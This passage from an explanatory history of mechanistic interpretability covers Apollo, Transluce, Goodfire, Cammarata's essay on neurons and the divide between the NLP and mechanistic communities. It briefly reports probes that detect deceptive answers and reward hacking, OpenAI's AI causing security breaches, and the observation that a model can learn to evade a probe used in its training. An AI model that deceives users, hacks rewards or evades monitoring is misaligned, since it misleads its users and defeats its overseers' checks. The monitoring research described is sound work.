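Each component P is as long as θ and stands for one mechanism. Many sets of components would add up to θ, so the training imposes two more conditions. First, a few components should be enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input. The method estimates how much each component affects the output, rebuilds the network from only the most important ones, and penalises any difference from the original output. Second, each component should be simple, meaning that its weight matrices act on only a few directions.

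The researchers tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network compresses five input features into two neurons, a standard example of superposition. The method recovered five components, one for each feature. But it was sensitive to its settings, and it was hard to scale because every component is as large as the whole network.

A second version in June 2025, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, reduced both problems. It splits each weight matrix into much smaller pieces and learns to predict which pieces matter for a given input. It then weakens the other pieces by random amounts and checks that the output hardly changes. If this holds over many random trials, those pieces were unimportant for that input. This test is stricter than the usual ablation, which shows little about what happens when several components are only partly removed.

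By then the work had moved to Goodfire. Lee Sharkey's MATS profile lists him as a principal investigator there, with a team that works on both methods.

Apollo continued to study simpler tools, training linear probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. In February 2025 its researchers reported that the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in their tests when set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations. They still considered the probes too unreliable to use alone. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, but no interpretability team. The monitoring team sells Watcher, a product that blocks unwanted actions by coding agents. Some of the research that Apollo had wanted to do outside the industry's influence continued at Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested.

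### Transluce

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher from MIT, launched Transluce in October 2024 as a nonprofit that builds open tools for examining AI systems. Its early funders included the philanthropic organisations Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures.

One of Transluce's first tools, Monitor, lets a person see which neurons are active while Llama 3.1 8B answers a question. Transluce labelled the neurons automatically by extending the method that OpenAI had applied to GPT-2. A language model proposed several descriptions of each neuron, and the one that best predicted the neuron's activity became the label.

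In Transluce's own example, a user asks a model whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger, and it answers 9.11. The user selects the wrong answer, and Monitor finds the neurons that contributed most to it. An AI assistant groups these neurons by their labels, and some groups look out of place, including one about dates and one about Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. When the user asks Monitor to switch off the Bible-verse neurons, the model gives the right answer. Transluce tried the same change on many similar comparisons, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points. The label alone could have been a coincidence, but the intervention shows that neurons active on verse numbers push the model towards the error, though not that the model thinks about scripture when it compares numbers.

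Transluce has since moved closer to evaluation. Its best-known product, Docent, helps people read long records of what AI agents did, without access to a model's internals. The nonprofit also agreed to send staff into OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026 to review the company's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

Under the published terms, Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides what they may see, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. A complete version of the report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.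 Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Goodfire: from Ember to biology

Goodfire is a venture-funded public benefit corporation in San Francisco, a form of company that can pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, who had worked together at the recruiting startup RippleMatch, founded it with Tom McGrath, formerly of DeepMind. Goodfire raised $7 million in its first round, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and announced in August 2024 (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*). In April 2025 it raised a further $50 million. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Menlo Ventures led this round and Anthropic took part. The announcement doesn't give the size of Anthropic's investment. Menlo is also a large investor in Anthropic.

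Goodfire was to use this money to develop Ember, a product that gave paying customers access to a model's internals. Goodfire trained SAEs on open-weight Llama models and ran the models on its own servers. Customers could send in text, see which features became active, search for a feature by description and turn it up or down. A company might, for example, adjust a chatbot's tone without retraining it, although prompting is free and often achieves the same result.

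Goodfire then moved towards designing models and studying scientific ones. Its next funding round was on 5 February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* described a "model design environment" for training, debugging and monitoring models, which is now sold as Silico. The company said that training guided by interpretability had halved a language model's hallucinations. A model can learn to evade a probe used in its training, so this result is reliable only if hallucinations were measured in a way that doesn't depend on the probe.

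Scientific models suit the company's methods better in one respect, because they may have learned something that no human knows. Goodfire's main example is a model from the startup Prima Mente that uses fragments of DNA from the blood to predict whether a person has Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire's researchers found that much of the information behind the predictions lay in the lengths of the fragments. They built a simple classifier from those lengths and reported that it also worked on a separate group of patients. The classifier doesn't need the original model, so other laboratories can test the finding without trusting the interpretability work behind it. Larger trials would be needed to show that doctors can use it.

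Goodfire still works on language models. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model cheats to get a high score, and describes probes built to detect it. Ai2, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, describes another project in which Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. That work depended on Ai2 publishing its models' training data, much as earlier work depended on Pythia.

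### Cammarata's argument about neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped to describe superposition at OpenAI, challenged the reason for using SAEs at all. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the evidence for superposition was misread and that most neurons can be understood as they are.

Cammarata's first piece of evidence is InceptionV1, the image classifier in which the Circuits team found tangled neurons. The team could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He repeated this with versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated concepts together, the small versions should have been more tangled. Instead,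 their neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger model has several for different kinds.

Cammarata also withdraws the original example. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car signal spread over dog neurons and concluded that the network was storing it there for later layers to use. He now says that nothing in the network uses it, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now says that the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape that both have.

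The evidence for language models is thinner. Cammarata examined samples of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimates that about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He argues that much of what looks like a mixture is the growth of a single job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the audits preliminary and warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and on what one accepts as a single job. The second judgement is difficult because a generous enough observer can find a connection between almost any two things.

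*Media Monitor* also reports criticism of the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the wider picture much. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

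Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, since a list of what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how millions of them produce an answer together. Cammarata has some support from Transluce, where Aryaman Arora and colleagues found in November 2025 that circuits traced through ordinary neurons were about as compact as circuits traced through SAE features. Cammarata's results on InceptionV1 are the strongest part of his case, because other researchers can retrain the model and check them. They weaken the best-known example of superposition but don't show that large language models avoid it. That claim depends on the language-model results in the companion paper.

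### Goodfire inside OpenAI

The Information reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. He and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to work out how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* puts the possible price at more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good, or at least be worth more, on its own.

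Goodfire agreed to send researchers instead. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's staff will use Goodfire's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models and help with "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

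The other assessors have a more public task, and even their access has drawn complaints. Altman had promised outsiders "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the limits on access might prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models would act against their users.

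Goodfire's work at OpenAI threatens its independence more than Anthropic's investment does. Anthropic was one of several investors in a round that another firm led, and Goodfire doesn't name it among the investors of 2026. Goodfire has also published work that questions the basis of Anthropic's SAE research, which a company Anthropic controlled would be unlikely to do. OpenAI, however, controls the models Goodfire studies there, uses the findings and may become a larger customer, or an owner, if the work goes well. Goodfire is therefore not an independent assessor of OpenAI, even though it is an independent company. This matters more than it would for Cammarata's essay, because outsiders can't repeat an analysis of OpenAI's unreleased models as they could retrain InceptionV1. Until Goodfire publishes terms like Transluce's, including who pays and whether it can report unfavourable results,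 its findings there are best treated as part of OpenAI's own safety work.

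## Two research cultures and the workshops where they met

The organisations described so far mostly trace their methods to Chris Olah's team. But researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the internals of language models since about 2016. They published mainly through the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from this older community, wrote *Mechanistic?* about the separation between the NLP and mechanistic interpretability communities. They argue that the word "mechanistic" had come to describe who did the research as much as how they did it.

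### Four meanings of one word

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability", and whether a study qualifies can depend on which one is meant. In 2017, for example, Yonatan Belinkov, who later helped found BlackboxNLP, and his colleagues studied what neural translation models learn about morphology, the internal structure of words. They trained probes on the models' internal activity but did not alter that activity to see whether the translations changed.

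| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic | Does the 2017 study count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model | No, because a probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the community that grew up around the term | No, because its authors belonged to the NLP community |
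| Broad cultural | Any research on AI interpretability, especially of language models | Yes |

Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition that would require a complete causal path from input to output. Most early work by Olah's team would not meet that definition.

In practice the definition has become looser. In a July 2024 talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) described the job as reverse engineering the algorithms that models learn. A year later he helped organise a workshop whose call for papers was open to any work that uses a network's internal states to understand it, which would have included Belinkov's study (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Updates, *Submissions Open! Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025*, 2025).

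### Two communities, one kind of model

By 2019 NLP researchers had used probes to look for grammar in language models, examined which words attention heads connect, and found individual neurons that track sentiment or syntax. The first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, was one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. In 2020 ACL gave interpretability its own track in the main programme.

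They had also learned how easily these methods mislead. Some probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking probes with a control task, in which the probe has to predict an arbitrary label assigned to each word. A probe that succeeds can memorise the labels, so its success on real grammar reveals little about the model. That year researchers also argued over whether attention explains a model's decisions. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*, and Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter answered with *Attention is not not Explanation*.

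Few people in mainstream machine learning followed any of this, because the field focused mainly on images. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. When Olah's group turned from images to language in 2021, it entered a field where others were already pursuing much the same goals.

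The people who followed Olah's group into work on language models often came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many believed that advanced AI could threaten human existence and that understanding models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only meetings. Some people concerned with AI risk opposed publishing such research at all because they feared it would help others build dangerous systems. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) still found the most accessible introductions scattered across blogs and reading lists. Many NLP researchers didn't know that this community existed, and its members may have assumed that NLP researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested.

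Newcomers could build a career without attending an ACL conference. MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, was a common way in from 2021. In summer 2024 it ran a ten-week research phase in Berkeley, and one participant co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. Open Philanthropy and other charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, gave millions of dollars in research grants. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in 2025, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Several popular guides for these newcomers began their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, and so left out the whole period when NLP researchers worked out the problems with probes.

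### Activation patching and the complaints of reinvention

Saphra and Wiegreffe's best example of the confusion is activation patching, a technique for testing what a part of a model does. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves the activity of a component, such as a neuron or an attention head. The researcher then runs the model on a slightly different prompt, replacing that component's activity with the saved values. If the model's answer shifts towards the one it gave to the first prompt, the component carries information that the answer depends on.

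Jesse Vig and colleagues used this method in 2020 to study gender bias. They gave the model phrases such as "The nurse said that", set selected neurons or attention heads to the activity they would have had if the phrase had been about a man, and measured how the model's preference between "he" and "she" changed. Atticus Geiger and colleagues published a closely related method the same year, at BlackboxNLP.

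Two years later, Nanda wrote *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* to provide a standard reference for the field. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to ROME, a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues, but classed ROME itself as not mechanistic. ROME used patching to find where a model stores facts, and then edited those facts. The technique came from Vig's earlier paper, and Belinkov was a co-author of both papers.

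The guide said that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture, its taste in research and its attitude to evidence. One could also defend the classification by purpose, since ROME used a mechanistic technique mainly to edit models, but the guide didn't separate the fields that way. The mistake about credit had been corrected by 2024, when the call for papers for an ICML workshop that Nanda helped to organise listed the work of Vig and Geiger ahead of ROME.

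By 2023 NLP researchers were complaining publicly. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many of the claims in one post had appeared in earlier work that the post didn't acknowledge. Michael Saxon also blamed ACL, whose limits on when authors could post and publicise preprints made its work less visible than that of rival conferences.

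Saphra and Wiegreffe give several reasons why the newcomers kept apart. The two groups had somewhat different interests. NLP researchers drew more on linguistics and automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines, while the mechanistic community concentrated on circuits and on how models change during training. Many in the mechanistic community also wanted to reach machine learning as a whole, and Nanda put considerable effort into rewriting one of his projects for a peer-reviewed machine-learning venue. ACL's preprint rules, which it dropped in 2024, were a particularly poor fit for people used to posting results on a forum.

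The newcomers also brought students and money. When Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech asked people about to start PhDs which area excited them most, the overwhelming answer was mechanistic interpretability. Many NLP researchers began to use the label for their own work. Saphra and Wiegreffe's explanation is that students need supervisors, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza". They credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular, but warn that some of the money could disappear if people worried about AI risk lose faith in interpretability.

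### How well the argument holds up

There is good evidence for two separate communities, but weaker evidence that the label "mechanistic" follows social networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers by their lead authors' backgrounds, counting a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors had entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability community or AI alignment, and as NLP if they had close ties to ACL's interpretability researchers. This builds part of the conclusion into the method. Much of the remaining evidence is selected citations and posts by annoyed colleagues. *Mechanistic?* doesn't count how often each group cites the other, which would be a better test and would also show whether the neglect was mutual.

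One of the complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite about the mechanistic community is also a poor fit for it. Belinkov wrote that a 2023 paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others ignored about five years of relevant research. That paper introduced representation engineering, which the ICML workshop's organisers gave in 2024 as an example of a "non-mechanistic" method that mechanistic research should try to beat. Zou and his co-authors were interested in AI safety, which may have been enough to make them look like part of the same group to NLP researchers. The complaint is therefore weaker evidence about one community, but it supports the larger point that people disagree about where the community ends.

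Lee Sharkey of Goodfire argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025) that the field took nearly all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of artificial neural networks as models of the mind. Neuroscientists had been recording neurons that respond to several unrelated things, a property they call "mixed selectivity", since perhaps 1998. The sparse coding behind SAEs dates from work on vision in the 1990s. Sharkey divides the field's history into a first wave from about 2012, when researchers showed that networks contain interpretable structure, and a second from 2022, built on superposition and SAEs. He thinks the second wave entered a crisis in 2025, when Google DeepMind published disappointing SAE results.

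NLP hardly appears in this account. Sharkey admits that his choice of ancestors is subjective and reflects his own route into the field, whose boundary he later called fairly arbitrary. Both histories can be true, since a method can have several origins, but they affect the charge of reinvention differently. If SAEs descend from neuroscience, NLP researchers can't claim them as their own, though by 2018 some of them had also used sparse codes to make word representations readable.

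Sharkey thinks that knowing the older neuroscience might have saved the mechanistic community some time, but not a huge amount. Ignoring NLP probably set it back more, because NLP researchers had studied the same kind of object with the same tools. They had learned from control tasks in 2019 that a method's successes don't mean much without a simple baseline. Google DeepMind's team applied that lesson when it compared SAEs with ordinary probes and changed direction as a result.

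### From BlackboxNLP to Seoul

The older community reached out first. Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit to ACL venues, and the organisers of BlackboxNLP 2023 asked some of them to join a panel on the divide. On that panel, Nanda conceded that his colleagues' growing interest in peer-reviewed conferences had not extended to specialised NLP ones. They preferred general machine-learning conferences and set up new workshops there, so most later meetings between the two communities took place under the name "mechanistic interpretability".

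NLP researchers attended anyway. The 2024 New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop (NEMI) ended with a panel on the state of the field. Wallace, who had co-written *Attention is not Explanation*, sat on it with Belinkov and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard and Google DeepMind. The other speakers included Samuel Marks, who had written a paper on SAE circuits with Belinkov that year. By then, such work was already hard to assign to one community based on its authors.

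The first mechanistic interpretability workshop at a major machine-learning conference was held at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024. The organisers wrote that much of the research still happened in "relatively disparate circles", with industry and academia using slightly different notation and terms. They included Nanda, Geiger, the physicist Max Tegmark and Mor Geva, an NLP researcher at Tel Aviv University. The panel included Saphra, Geiger, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind. The workshop received more than 140 papers and accepted 93. One of its honourable mentions went to a paper on the problems of using causal experiments to explain neural networks. *Mechanistic?* argues that the field has grown vague on this subject.

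The second workshop, at the NeurIPS conference in San Diego on 7 December 2025, drew over 600 people. NeurIPS's conference programme lists Wiegreffe and Nanda among the organisers, but the workshop's own page leaves Wiegreffe out. That page, NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025), also names a director of MATS on the committee. Olah and Been Kim of Google DeepMind gave keynotes. Kim and Julius Adebayo, one of the organisers, had co-written a well-known 2018 paper showing that some saliency maps hardly change when a network's weights are randomised. They had helped create the scepticism about saliency maps that led Olah to use the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set his work apart.

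The label was also returning to computer vision. Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues organised a workshop, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, at the field's main conference in 2025. In their proposal, *The first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision*, posted on the charitable funding site Manifund, they complained that most interpretability research was moving to language models and leaving vision behind. The separation between research communities also remained a problem. On the same day as the NeurIPS workshop, another workshop at that conference brought together AI researchers and cognitive scientists. Its organisers wrote that AI research had neglected the methods of cognitive science partly because the two fields were so separate.

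The organisers of the third workshop, held in Seoul in July 2026, had to compete for a place at ICML. The conference received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 44 (ICML, 2026). In 2024 the organisers had refused work already accepted at another conference, but the 2026 call welcomed papers from ICML's main programme (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Updates, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). This made the workshop more useful as a place to meet and less of a substitute for publishing elsewhere.

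In their proposal for the Seoul workshop, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno built the programme around the disagreement between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. Both sides had long called themselves mechanistic, and who belonged was no longer the main question. Arguments over methods did not always follow the division between the communities either. Stanford researchers had reported that simple baselines beat SAEs at steering language models, and a paper written in reply argued that SAEs could beat those baselines after all. In June 2026 Chris Potts, who had supervised the Stanford work and co-written Geiger's 2020 paper on patching, responded with a mock rap song, which he describes in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026). One verse attacks SAEs and the other attacks causal interpretability, his own speciality.

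### A shared survey

Members of both communities published a joint survey of the field in 2026. Fazl Barez, who had helped organise the 2024 and 2025 workshops, led it with Tung-Yu Wu, and Saphra was a co-author. The senior advisers included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Geva, Biderman and Hassan Sajjad, one of Belinkov's co-authors on the 2017 study of morphology. Biderman had also worked on the January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues.

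The survey begins its history long before Olah. Barez and colleagues mention Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on how a network can spread a concept across several neurons, and Jeffrey Elman's 1991 analysis of a small network's internal states as it read a sentence word by word. They compare today's search for circuits with efforts in the 1990s to extract simple abstract machines from recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time. They treat Sharkey's sparse coding and Saphra's probes as part of the same history.

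The survey gives a milder account than *Mechanistic?* of how the communities came together. It describes research on language and on vision as often running separately despite asking related questions, and scattered communities as converging on the name "mechanistic interpretability" as interest in networks' internals grew. This passage leaves out forums, grants and quarrels over credit. People from both sides could probably agree with it, but because Saphra co-wrote the survey, it doesn't independently confirm her earlier account. The difference in publishing habits is still visible in the survey's chart of methods, which prints formally published work in orange and work without peer review in green.

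In the survey, Barez and colleagues also write that much of the older research can count as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, even though it predates the term. They cite Belinkov's 2017 work among the papers that made probes popular. However, they list probing separately from mechanistic interpretability when they classify current methods.
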